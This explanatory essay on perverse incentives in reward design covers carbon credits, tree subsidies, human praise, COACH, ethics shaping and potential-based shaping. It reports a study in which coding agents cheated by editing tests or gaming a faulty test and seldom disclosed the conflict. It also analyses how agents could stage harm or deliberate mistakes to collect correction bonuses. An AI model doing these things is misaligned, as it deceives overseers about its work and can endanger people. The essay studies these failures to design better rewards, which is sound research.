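Regulators tried several times to fix the CDM. They excluded newly built factories from the start, so nobody could open a plant just to earn credits. They also based each plant's limit on its behaviour up to 2004, but the scheme had become public in 2003, so managers had time to raise their limits by producing more waste. In 2005 China imposed a 65% tax on credit revenue. At €10 per credit, the tax still left a factory about €41,000 for each tonne of waste destroyed.

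The CDM's board suspended the crediting method in 2010, according to the campaign group Carbon Market Watch (2011). A later version gave credits for waste equal to only 1% of coolant output. Even a very efficient plant produces about 1.4%, so running the process badly no longer earned extra credits. The European Union and New Zealand barred companies in their carbon markets from using HFC-23 credits at all.

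### Subsidies for planting trees

Chile's Decree Law 701, in force from 1974 to 2012, covered 75% of a landowner's cost of planting trees, but not the cost of clearing native forest to make room for them. The law restricted subsidies on land that already had forest, but officials rarely enforced this. In several documented cases, owners got around the restriction by turning native forest into farmland for a while before planting it. Clearing took labour, and the owner gave up whatever the native forest would have earned, but a plantation was often profitable enough to make up for both.

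Robert Heilmayr, Cristian Echeverría and Eric Lambin estimated the subsidy's effect from land-use maps for 1986 to 2011. They modelled how landowners respond to the profits from different uses of land, then simulated the same period with and without payments. The subsidy added about 42,000 hectares of plantation and reduced native forest by about 12,000 hectares. Most of the loss was direct clearing, and the rest was land where native forest would have grown back if nobody had put a plantation there.

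Native forests in Chile hold more species than plantations and usually store more carbon. The subsidies therefore failed to increase carbon storage and accelerated the loss of biodiversity (Stanford News, 2020). In the simulation, stored carbon fell by 46,000 tonnes, plus or minus 87,000, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The main rival explanation is that forestry was profitable without help, and the study largely supports it. In its simulation, the subsidy accounts for only about 3% of the growth in plantations and 5% of the net loss of native forest. *Forest plantation subsidies* (España, Arriagada and colleagues, 2022) found a larger effect on planting when it compared participants with similar landowners between 1998 and 2013. Participants had about 13% more forested area than they would have had without the subsidy. That figure covers only participants, not a whole region as the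 simulation does, and it does not show how much native forest they cleared. *Are forest plantation subsidies affecting land use change and off-farm income?* (Bopp, Engler and colleagues, 2020) did find that subsidised planting reduced native forest on individual small farms.

Chile's case isn't strictly a positive cycle, because an owner can clear an old forest only once and the plantation does not bring it back. The incentive arises because a payment for planting rewards new trees without subtracting the forest they replaced. When Heilmayr and his co-authors simulated strict enforcement of the existing restriction, the subsidy still added 29,000 hectares of plantation, caused no extra direct clearing and increased stored carbon by 573,000 tonnes. Chile did not test this while the law was in force. In 2019 its politicians were debating whether to revive the subsidy to meet the country's climate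 commitments.

### How far do these cases carry over to a learning agent?

People weigh payments against moral objections and other concerns that a reward function usually leaves out. The villagers around Bangalore preferred to bring Nicholson live cobras for him to kill, and he thought this was because they objected to killing an animal that had done them no harm. A district officer in northern India reported that even professional snake-catchers would not catch a venomous snake unless promised that it would be spared. Such scruples can weaken a bounty's good effects as well as its bad ones. A reinforcement-learning agent has no such scruples unless it acquires them in training.

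Law and reputation can also deter people from causing harm. Someone who breeds pests for the bounty risks prosecution for fraud, and a company that inflates its waste to earn credits risks bad publicity and exclusion from the market. A designer could add a penalty as a substitute for the law, but it would work only if the system detected the harmful act. Chile's rule against subsidising cleared land had little effect because enforcement was weak.

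People can exploit a scheme as soon as they read its rules. CDM plants, for example, could start producing more waste before they had received any credits. The Q-learning agent described earlier has to discover the exploit by trial and error, but an agent that can plan, or a language model that can read a description of its reward, may not need to.

Schemes for people can also change while they run. Madras cut its bounty after little more than a year, and the CDM's board acted about four years after the first HFC-23 credits. A designer can also revise an agent's reward after noticing a problem, but a simulated agent can repeat a cycle that earns reward thousands of times before anyone looks. Revisions do not always help, either. The Russian projects dropped their safeguards just as the CDM's troubles with the same gas were in the news, and their auditor approved the results.

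## Do people who teach by praise reward going in circles?

Instead of fixing the size of an ethical bonus in advance, a designer can have people watch an agent and approve or disapprove of what it does, and let the agent train on their reactions. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked people to train virtual dogs, and most of them rewarded a walk that ended where it began. They did this even though a person, unlike a formula, can stop rewarding an agent they see going in circles.

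### The dog and the garden

The dogs moved on a grid of nine tiles. A path led from the bottom left corner up to the top left, then right to a house in the top right corner. The other four tiles were a garden. Participants had to teach the dogs to reach the house by the path without entering the garden. After each move, they gave feedback on a slider that ran from −1 (a mild shock) to +1 (a few treats), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

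In Experiment 1, 39 people each reacted to all 24 possible moves on the grid, each made by a different dog, so the researchers could add up each person's reactions along any route. They looked at a six-move loop, shown here with the scores of an imaginary strict trainer who gives +1 for a right move and −1 for a wrong one.

| Move | Where it takes the dog | Strict trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Along the path | +1 |
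| Up | To the corner of the path | +1 |
| Right | One step short of the house | +1 |
| Down | Into the garden | −1 |
| Down | Further through the garden | −1 |
| Left | Out of the garden, back to the start | +1 |

The strict trainer gives a net reward of 2 per lap. With a discount factor of 0.95, circling for ever is worth about 7.4 and walking straight into the house about 3.7, so a dog that maximises its total reward never goes in. The real participants gave less but still averaged +1.20 per lap, and 36 of the 39 gave a net reward for the loop. About nine in ten also said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises, the same mix as in the loop, to nothing at all.

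Of the 39 participants, 17 reacted much like the strict trainer. Another 17 praised any step that kept the dog on the path, even a step away from the house. Their dogs could collect praise by walking back and forth between two path tiles, without ever being scolded. Misunderstanding explains little of this, because 12 of the second group had mentioned the house when they described the task beforehand. Only one participant gave feedback suited to a reward-maximising dog.

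Nobody in Experiment 1 saw a dog complete the loop, so the participants had no chance to notice the problem. In Experiment 2, 37 people trained a single dog over eight game days. The dog followed a script in which it improved, did the task perfectly on days 6 and 7, and walked the loop on day 8. The participants' ratings of the dog closely followed its true ability, so they knew it had learned the task. They still gave the loop an average reward of +0.67, and 24 of the 37 gave it a net reward. Rewards for correct steps had shrunk by then but had not disappeared. One lap is a weak test because a trainer might start punishing the loop only when the dog repeats it.

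### Payment or information

Ho and colleagues attribute the result to what people mean by praise. If praise is a reward for the learner to accumulate, the trainer has to make sure the learner can't gain reward overall by returning to where it started, as the bicycle did by circling. If praise instead tells the learner that its last action was correct, the trainer has no reason to keep a running total. Praising a dog for leaving the garden makes sense as information, even though it also rewards the dog for having gone in.

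A learner can use praise as information by asking which behaviour the trainer probably has in mind. Let π* be that target policy and h the history so far, in which the learner took action aᵢ in state sᵢ and received feedback fᵢ. Then, by Bayes' rule,

P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × ∏ P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*)

The learner starts with a probability for each possible target and raises the probability of those that would make the feedback likely. A second "good dog" for the same step makes the learner more certain that the step is right, but doesn't make the step worth repeating for its own sake.

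*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) applies the distinction to a moral lesson in which a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares only for the praise, she could take a toy back to share it again, and she has no reason to share when he is away. If she takes the praise as a sign that sharing is worthwhile, she may keep sharing without him and may even come to enjoy it.

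People do look for messages of this kind. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) ran online experiments, reported in *What people learn from punishment*, to measure what observers infer when an authority punishes someone. They found that a punishment can teach a norm to some observers while making others doubt the authority's legitimacy, and that both reactions can be rational. So informative feedback can still teach the wrong lesson, depending on what the learner already believes about the teacher.

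### What happens when the learner exploits the praise

The dogs in the 2015 study did not respond to their trainers. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) used learners that did, in three experiments of 180 people each. Some participants trained a program that maximised its total reward, and others trained one that inferred the target behaviour from feedback. Training lasted ten game days, with at most ten moves a day.

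Participants taught both kinds of program to stay on the path, but only the programs that inferred the target consistently went into the house. The reward-maximisers stayed outside collecting praise, and participants did not respond by reducing it. In the first of the three experiments, they gave more praise to the programs that could plan ahead, which were the best at exploiting it. The result was similar when the learner appeared as a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

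A simulated trainer taught all the reward-maximising programs the full task by highly rewarding entry into the house and punishing steps backwards or into the garden. The participants, who had up to 100 moves, didn't find this strategy or didn't want to use it. They might have found it with more time or with something serious at stake.

Two further experiments in the same paper test other explanations, including that people treat biscuits as payment and words only as information. Ho and colleagues gave 40 people a feedback scale of shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and another 40 a scale of scolding and praise. The feedback of 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second contained at least one profitable loop, so the type of reward made little difference.

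The other experiment somewhat supports the idea that people correct themselves. When a dog did the task perfectly for seven days before walking the loop, 41 trainers gave the loop +0.19 on average, which is indistinguishable from zero. They had gradually reduced their praise for a task the dog had mastered. Reducing praise this way would not have helped with a learner that found the loop earlier, because that learner would never have had seven perfect days.

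### When the bonus comes from human approval

Suppose people supply the ethical bonus in the Safe/Danger example by approving of each rescue, and the agent maximises the sum of their approval. The loop is then available as before, with one difference. A person who sees the agent endanger somebody will disapprove. If this costs the agent d, on top of the 2 it already loses, the cycle pays only when

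γ(b − 1) > 2 + d

For a bonus of 10, any d above about 6.6 removes the profit. A trainer who gives 10 for a rescue would presumably take off at least that much for pushing someone into the water. The dogs kept repeating their loop despite the punishments partly because it had four praised moves for every two punished ones. A rescue could have the same imbalance if the trainer separately praised the agent for swimming out, reaching the person and bringing them back.

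Trainers may also be too generous. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) reviews earlier tests in which people gave more positive than negative feedback, and 17% kept praising a program that played Tetris terribly. Trainers also can't disapprove of a mistake that they don't notice. If the agent leaves the pool gate open and nobody connects this with the accident that follows, d is zero and the rescue earns full approval.

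A learner that treats approval as information would conclude from the same praise that rescuing someone in danger is right, which gives it no reason to put anyone in danger. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) says more generally that feedback may concern one action, a mistaken guess about the goal, a general preference or the limits of acceptable help, and that designers should not treat these as interchangeable.

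### COACH

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) is an algorithm that avoids treating praise as reward. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, based it on another experiment with virtual dogs. Every participant saw the same mediocre performance in the last of three rounds, but the dog had previously done worse, the same or better. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants gave the first step of that round an average of +9.8 if the dog was improving, −18.3 if it was steady and −10.8 if it was getting worse. They judged the step against what they had come to expect.

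The mathematical counterpart of this judgement is the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the value of the agent's current policy, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a first and then following that policy. The advantage is positive if the action is better than the agent's usual conduct. COACH assumes that a trainer's feedback f estimates this quantity, and after each action it changes the policy's adjustable numbers θ by

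Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more likely, and α sets the size of the step. Dividing by π(s, a), the action's current probability, keeps common actions from becoming more likely just because the agent tries them more often. Praise makes the last action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves its probability unchanged.

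Suppose a trainer counts each step that a person spends in danger as a loss of 10, ignores any burden on the agent, and rewards each act by how much better it is than the agent's usual conduct. If the agent always waits in Safe but rescues only half the time in Danger, a rescue earns about +9 and endangering someone earns about −18. Once the agent always rescues, a rescue earns 0 and endangering someone earns −9.5. In both cases, endangering someone and then rescuing them earns a negative total. More generally, the advantages in any state average out to zero over the agent's own choices, so it can't expect to gain reward by visiting one state rather than another.

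In a simulated grid, MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and with TAMER, an older method that predicts the trainer's reaction to each action and picks the action with the best predicted reaction, without looking further ahead. When every correct move received praise, Q-learning went in loops to collect more reward and put off reaching the goal, which would have ended the run. COACH and TAMER both learned the task. When the feedback followed the advantage, COACH did best, and TAMER failed to improve at all in 29% of runs.

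A small wheeled robot also learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. The trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately reduced the praise as the robot improved, so the result doesn't show how well an ordinary user would do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended the method to agents that learn from raw images in the game Minecraft.

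COACH's protection depends on how the trainer gives feedback. When praise comes late, the algorithm can use an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of recent actions, to strengthen earlier actions too. If the agent secretly pushes a swimmer into a pool and then earns praise for the rescue, the trace also strengthens the push. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) proves that E-COACH, its corrected version of COACH, works towards the highest discounted sum of rewards if the trainer's rewards are fixed. A trainer who gives 10 for every rescue, no matter how routine, therefore brings back the incentive to endanger people.

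Shah and colleagues also show that adding up praise can be harmless. If a trainer gives 1 for every correct action and 0 for every other action, the policy with the highest total is the one the trainer wants, provided the praise continues for as long as the agent behaves correctly. In the Safe/Danger example, this would mean giving 10 for each step of waiting in Safe as well as for each rescue. Waiting forever would then be worth 200, compared with 67 for the endanger-and-rescue cycle. But the trainer would have to praise every uneventful step, and the participants who trained dogs gradually gave smaller rewards for good behaviour they had come to expect.

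*MONA* (2025) trains an agent to maximise only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards don't count towards the choice, so the agent gains nothing from endangering a person now to collect a rescue bonus later, unless the overseer approves of the dangerous act itself. The overseer therefore has to judge single actions well, which *MONA* treats as the easier problem, though an overseer could still approve of leaving a gate open if it saved time and looked harmless.

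## What happened when agents were trained with bonuses for helping or correcting?

A designer can base an ethical bonus on records of how people behave, so nobody has to watch and judge the agent. Yueh-Hua Wu and Shou-De Lin introduced a method for this, "ethics shaping", in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They assume that most people behave decently whatever they are doing. A shopping robot could then use records of people jogging or wandering about to learn to help a lost child, and its designer would only have to write a reward for the shopping.

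### How ethics shaping sets the bonus

Suppose that people take a certain action in a certain state with probability h, and that the agent currently takes it with probability q. Wu and Lin estimate h by counting what the people in the records did, and q follows from the agent's own value estimates. The shaping reward for the action is

F = +B × D, if q is below h and h is high

F = −C × D, if q is above h and h is close to zero

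F = 0 otherwise

The designer chooses the positive numbers B and C. D is the sum of q ln(q/h) over all actions available in that state, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. D is zero when the agent's choices match the human ones.

An agent that is less inclined than people to stop for a badly injured person earns a bonus each time it stops. An agent that is more inclined than people to cut in line loses reward each time it does.

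This method finds ethical choices only indirectly. People heading to different places make different choices at the same spot, so a choice that nearly all of them make probably has little to do with where they are going. But that choice may not be a moral one. For example, if everyone in the records keeps to the left of a corridor, the agent earns a bonus for keeping left.

This bonus shrinks as the agent learns, unlike the fixed bonus of 10 in the Safe/Danger example. Suppose people rescue someone in danger 95% of the time and leave them there 5% of the time.

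| How often the agent rescues | Bonus for a rescue |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.38 × B |
| 50% | 0.83 × B |
| 90% | 0.02 × B |
| 95% | 0 |

The people who trained virtual dogs did something similar when they reduced their praise for a task the dog had mastered. Reducing the bonus makes manufactured harm hard to sustain, because an agent that rescues as reliably as people do gets no bonus for a rescue and so gains nothing by endangering anyone. The penalty also discourages the agent from pushing people into the water, since people rarely do this to each other. The protection is weaker early in training, when a rescue can earn a large bonus, and in situations the records do not cover.

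### Crying babies and stranded pedestrians

Wu and Lin's simplest test, *Grab a Milk*, takes place on a 10-by-10 grid. A robot starts in one corner and has to reach a carton of milk in the opposite one. Its base reward is 20 for getting the milk and −1 for every other move. The grid also contains 16 babies, five of them crying. Moving onto a crying baby's square comforts the baby, and moving onto a quiet baby's square hurts it, but neither affects the base reward. The 48,620 shortest routes are all 18 steps long and earn the same base reward, so training on that reward alone doesn't favor the routes that spare the quiet babies.

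Over 1,000 runs, the robot with ethics shaping stepped on fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones, on average, than the robot without it. Over 150 runs, it learned to reach the milk about as quickly on average. It also comforted more babies than the "humans" whose behaviour it learned from. Wu and Lin attribute this to planning. The humans reacted only to a baby right next to them, while reinforcement learning passes the value of a later bonus back to earlier moves, so the robot could learn a route past several babies.

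In *Driving and Rescuing*, a car moves through slower traffic and can go straight or change lanes. It loses 20 points for a collision and gains 0.5 for driving straight. Elderly people with dementia are stranded on the road, and the car rescues them by driving through their position, which takes no time. Over 150 runs, the car with ethics shaping rescued significantly more people than the car without it. It collided about as often and earned slightly less driving reward, as expected when a rescue requires a lane change. In a companion test where the car should avoid injured cats, ethics shaping significantly reduced the number it hit, with no significant loss of driving reward.

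The human data in all of these tests was simulated. In *Grab a Milk*, it came from random walks that followed two rules 95% of the time: avoid quiet babies, and comfort a crying baby on a neighbouring square. Wu and Lin generated the driving data from rules as well. The experiments therefore show that an agent can recover ethical rules that researchers have put into the data, but not that records of real pedestrians or drivers would contain such rules clearly enough. Wu and Lin also report each method's best result across several settings of the learning rate, the discount factor and the sizes of B and C, so a designer who has to guess these numbers may do worse.

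### Could these tests have revealed manufactured harm?

In none of the tests could the agent create a need and then earn the bonus for meeting it. The car cannot put a confused pedestrian on the road. The robot can hurt a quiet baby by stepping on it, but Wu and Lin do not describe hurt babies as starting to cry, so the injury does not lead to a later bonus for comforting. If it did, *Grab a Milk* would be a good test for manufactured harm, because the robot could step on a quiet baby, step off, and return to comfort it. The fact that no agent caused harm to earn a bonus is therefore no evidence that the bonus was safe.

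The robot might still have been able to earn the bonus for the same baby twice, though this would not hurt anyone. Its state records only its own position, so a baby it has just comforted looks the same as one still crying, and the shaping reward depends only on the current state and action. Unless the simulation kept a separate record of comforted babies, the robot could step off a baby's square and back on for another bonus. Wu and Lin do not say whether it kept such a record, or whether their count of babies helped includes repeat visits. Each move subtracts 1 from the robot's reward, so the round trip would raise its total if the bonus were above about 2. The shaped robot learned to reach the milk without much delay, so it probably didn't settle into this loop, perhaps because the bonus shrank.

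The way researchers compare agents makes the problem harder to notice. Vishwanath and colleagues found that research teams rarely share test environments and generally compare an ethical agent with one that has no ethical component. An agent that staged its rescues would easily beat that baseline on the number of people rescued.

### Rewarding praiseworthy acts

In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) object that methods such as ethics shaping, which learn from human behaviour, can align an agent with people's habits without making it ethical. They instead ask the designer to write down the moral value as a set of norms that forbid or require certain actions, together with a score from −1 to 1 for how blameworthy or praiseworthy an action is. The score allows an act to count as good without being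 required.

The ethical reward adds the two parts together. The agent loses 1 for each norm it breaks and gains up to 1 for a praiseworthy act. An action that is blameworthy but permitted earns 0, because Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues did not want to restrict the agent any further. The agent then trains on

R′ = R + w × (penalties for broken norms + rewards for praiseworthy acts)

where R is the base reward and w is a weight. They call a policy ethical if it breaks no norms and collects as much reward for praiseworthy acts as any policy can. Their algorithm finds the smallest weight above which the best policy for the agent is an ethical one, and they prove that such a weight exists whenever an ethical policy does.

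Such bonuses were tried in the public civility game, in which rubbish blocks an agent's way to work. The agent receives a reward of 20 for arriving and −1 for each step before that. The game's one norm forbids hitting the other agent with the rubbish, and its one praiseworthy act is putting the rubbish in the bin. Which of three policies is best depends on the weight given to the ethical reward.

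| Policy | Base reward | Ethical reward | Best when the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish aside without regard for others | 4.67 | −0.5 | below 5.2 |
| Only avoid hitting the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Take the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

With a weight of 7.1 and a discount factor of 0.7, a Q-learning agent settled on using the bin in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

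The game has no upper limit on the weight, whereas in the Safe/Danger example a bonus of 2 was safe and a bonus of 10 was not. This is because the agent in the game comes across only one piece of rubbish and has no action that produces more. The game therefore also can't show whether an agent would create harm to earn a bonus for correcting it.

Suppose the agent could also drop litter beside the bin in one step and bin it in the next, which no norm in the game forbids. An agent that did this forever would raise its ethical reward from 0.24 to about 0.47, but it would never get to work and its base reward would fall to about −3.3. It would now count as the ethical agent under the definition above, because it breaks no norm and collects the most reward for praiseworthy acts. At a weight of 7.1, the agent would still earn more by binning the first piece and going to work. But the algorithm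 looks for a weight at which the "ethical" policy is optimal, so it would raise the weight to about 17. The proof would still be correct, but it would guarantee an agent that keeps littering and binning instead of going to work.

A designer who foresaw this could add a norm against littering. The agent would then lose 1 for dropping the litter and gain 0.7, after discounting, for binning it a step later, a net loss of 0.3 per round. More generally, a single praiseworthy act can never make up for an earlier violation, because it earns at most 1 and is discounted for coming later. But several acts together can. For example, an agent that scattered a bag of rubbish and then binned three pieces, one per step, would lose 1 and gain about 1.53. The proof would also no longer apply, because it assumes that some policy both obeys every norm and collects the most reward for praiseworthy acts, and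 here only an agent that litters can collect the most.

The same research group later extended the approach to several moral values at once in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026). Knoks and Slavkovik note that this line of work now treats the agent's own task as one more value, called "achievement".

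### Bonuses for correcting one's own answer

Unlike the robot and the car, a language model can create the problem it later solves. If training rewards it for correcting its mistakes, it can make a mistake on purpose. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) used a reward that could have encouraged this.

The training was meant to teach models to improve an answer without outside help. The model answers a maths or programming problem, is told that its answer might contain an error, and tries again. It gets the same instruction whether or not its first answer was right. In one example, the trained model first states that 192 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7, then corrects this to 3.

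Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, got 52.6% of the problems on a maths test right on its first attempt but only 41.4% on its second. It changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 15.8% of the problems and a wrong answer to a correct one on 4.6%.

Kumar and colleagues first tried training the model to imitate its own successful corrections, in which it had changed a wrong answer to a right one. The model then changed right answers to wrong ones even more often than before, on 19.6% of problems. It had seen only examples in which the first answer needed fixing, and it did not learn when to leave an answer alone. Its first answers did not get worse, so it had learned to make needless corrections but had not learned to make mistakes first. When the researchers added examples in which both answers were right, the model changed right answers to wrong ones on 2.2% of problems.

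Ordinary reinforcement learning failed in a different way. The model learned to give the best first answer it could and then hardly change it. To make correction more attractive, Kumar and colleagues added a bonus for improvement. Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong. The objective adds up the scores for both attempts, and the bonus is α(r₂ − r₁), for a total of

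r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) = (1 − α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂

There is also a small penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1 and used 10, which gives these totals:

| First answer | Second answer | Scores | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | +10 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

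If α is above 1, a correct first answer lowers this total, so a model that maximised it would get the first answer wrong on purpose whenever it was confident of getting the second one right.

Unlike the bicycle's bonus, this one takes away as much for spoiling an answer as it gives for repairing one. But it doesn't penalize a wrong first answer, so the model can give one deliberately and then earn 10 for correcting it. If a correct first answer also earned 10, two right answers would total 12 and a staged correction would still total 11, so the model would do better to answer correctly from the start.

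To gain from failing deliberately, a model must also be able to correct its answer. After training, the model corrected only 14.5% of its wrong answers on the maths test. At that rate, a wrong first answer earns an average total reward of about 1.6, slightly less than the 1.7 for a right one, so an honest mistake brings no advantage. But if the model already knows the right answer, it can deliberately give a wrong one first and earn close to 11 by correcting it on the second attempt.

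### Why the models did not fail on purpose

Kumar and colleagues trained the model's first answer on r₁ alone and its second answer on r₂ plus the bonus, which is equivalent to using a discount factor of 0. As in *MONA*, a later reward cannot make an earlier action look better, so the first answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. This works as a defence against deliberate mistakes, although Kumar and colleagues describe it only as a detail of the reward function.

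The results show no sign of deliberate failure, which would have lowered the accuracy of first answers. On the maths test, first-answer accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%, and second answers reached 64.4%. A model trained the same way but without the bonus scored 60.0% on first answers and 62.6% on second answers, so the bonus slightly improved second answers and left first answers unchanged. On a programming test, first-answer accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of about two problems out of 164.

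The safeguard that removed the gain from deliberate mistakes also removed the special reward for corrections. By the time the model writes its second answer, the first is already right or wrong, so the amount the bonus subtracts for it is fixed. If the first answer was wrong, a right second answer earns 11 and a wrong one earns 0. If the first was right, a right second answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −10. Being right is worth 11 more than being wrong in both cases, so the bonus no longer favours correcting a mistake over keeping a good answer. Its main effect is to make the second answer count 11 times as much as it otherwise would.

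Kumar and colleagues did try letting later rewards count towards the first answer, with a discount factor of 0.8. The model again gave its best answer first and left it unchanged. But they report this test only for α = 1, where two right answers earn 1.8 and a deliberate mistake followed by a correction earns 1.6. Staging a correction earns more only when α exceeds 1.25. At the α of 10 that they used elsewhere, it would earn 8.8. They report no results for that combination, which would be the most revealing.

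### Do models plant faults in order to fix them?

None of these experiments produced a clear case of an agent causing harm or planting a fault to earn a bonus for fixing it. This is weak evidence of safety, because the robot, the car and the agent on its way to work had no means of doing so, and Kumar and colleagues' training method removed the incentive.

Recent language models exploit a badly designed measure of success when they have the chance. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave coding agents 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests. One test contradicted the specification, so no correct program could pass all five. The instructions told the agents to follow the specification and not to modify the test file, but also stated that a task was accepted only when every test passed. Editing the tests or writing code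 that passed the faulty one counted as cheating.

In the main experiment of 600 attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated 86% of the time, Qwen3.7-Plus 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 65%. These three models recognised the contradiction in their reasoning 95% of the time but clearly disclosed it only 27% of the time. Two Claude models never cheated. Asking the models about hypothetical dilemmas beforehand would not have identified the ones that cheated, since GPT-5.6 Sol had never endorsed a shortcut in its answers.

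Cheating on a test is different from planting a fault in order to fix it. Ozer and Nti had no reason to look for planted faults, because their agents had one task at a time and no bonus for repairs. Their results do suggest that some current models would notice a profitable loophole and use it. They also suggest a simple remedy for some cases. When the researchers added one sentence saying that the specification takes priority over the tests, no model cheated in 280 further attempts, including attempts by models that had cheated most of the time. The added sentence resolved a conflict between two instructions, and it may be less effective when a reward has already trained a model to cheat.

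Software would be a good place for a direct test, because an agent that can repair a program can usually break it too. Researchers could reward one group of agents for each bug they fix and another group for how well the program works at the end, then count the bugs each group introduces.

As an even simpler test, researchers could repeat the self-correction experiment with α at 10 and let the bonus count towards the first answer. If the model learned to make mistakes on purpose so that it could correct them, its first answers would get worse while its second answers stayed accurate. To tell deliberate mistakes from a general loss of ability, researchers could then tell the model that it has only one attempt and see whether it gets the problems right.

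## How does potential-based shaping remove the profit from a cycle?

The simulated bicycle, the dogs trained by praise and the agent in the Safe/Danger example could all profit from going in circles. A designer could prevent this by adding a loss to match each gain, but could easily miss one in a large environment. In their 1999 paper, Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to calculate extra rewards so that the gains and losses always match.

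The designer first assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is high for good states and low for bad ones. The shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is then

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's discount factor. Apart from the discount, the agent earns the change in potential. Klassen applies this to the row of four positions in which a bonus of 3 for each forward step made it profitable to step back and forth. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and no discounting, a forward step still earns 3, but a step back now loses 3. One step each way leaves the agent 2 worse off, which is just the cost of making two moves.

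### Why the shaping rewards cancel

Suppose an agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂), which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Over T steps, the total is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

This is a *telescoping* sum. If the run never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards zero and the total becomes −Φ(s₀). The agent is in s₀ before it makes any choices, so its choices can't change the total.

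The last step assumes that the potential is bounded, meaning that it stays within fixed limits. This is always true when there are finitely many states. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave point out in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) that with an unbounded potential, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) may not shrink to zero, and the shaping can then change which policy is best.

With a bounded potential, shaping changes the value of every policy π in the same way:

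V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

If one policy's expected return was 5 higher than another's before shaping, it is still 5 higher afterwards. The optimal policies therefore stay the same, a property called *policy invariance*. This is true even when outcomes are random, because the cancellation holds on every path the agent might take, and therefore on average.

One can also prove the theorem from the values of single actions. The best achievable value of taking action a in state s satisfies the Bellman equation, which equates it with the next reward plus the discounted value of continuing as well as possible:

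Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped task, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. The equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so the action values in the shaped task are Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, so subtracting it doesn't change which action is best.

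Eric Wiewiora later found another way to understand the result, which Parr includes in *Shaping* (2024), a lecture at Brown University. For a method such as Q-learning, potential-based shaping has the same effect as leaving the rewards unchanged and starting the agent's estimates at Φ(s) instead of zero. The potential is therefore a first guess at how good each state is, which the agent corrects through experience.

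### A potential for the Safe/Danger example

Suppose the designer replaces the bonus of 10 with a potential of −10 for Danger and 0 for Safe. At γ = 0.95, the rewards are:

| State | Action | Next state | Base reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Wait | Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe | Endanger | Danger | −2 | −9.5 | −11.5 |
| Danger | Rescue | Safe | −1 | +10 | 9 |
| Danger | Leave | Danger | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |

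A rescue still earns 10, as it did with the bonus, but the agent now loses 9.5 when the person enters Danger. Starting from Safe, the shaping rewards for endangering and then rescuing the person add up to

−9.5 + 0.95 × 10 = 0

Only the action penalties are left, −2 for endangering and −0.95 for the rescue one step later. Repeating the cycle forever is worth about −30, compared with about 67 under the plain bonus. The size of the potential doesn't matter. If Danger had a potential of −1,000, the agent would lose 950 entering that state and gain 1,000 leaving it, which again cancels after discounting. The designer therefore no longer has to cap the reward for a rescue.

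Potential-based shaping takes reward from the agent when the person enters Danger and returns it when the person leaves, with a little extra to make up for the discount, so the two changes cancel out. Chile's subsidy for planting trees had no matching charge for the forest that landowners cleared.

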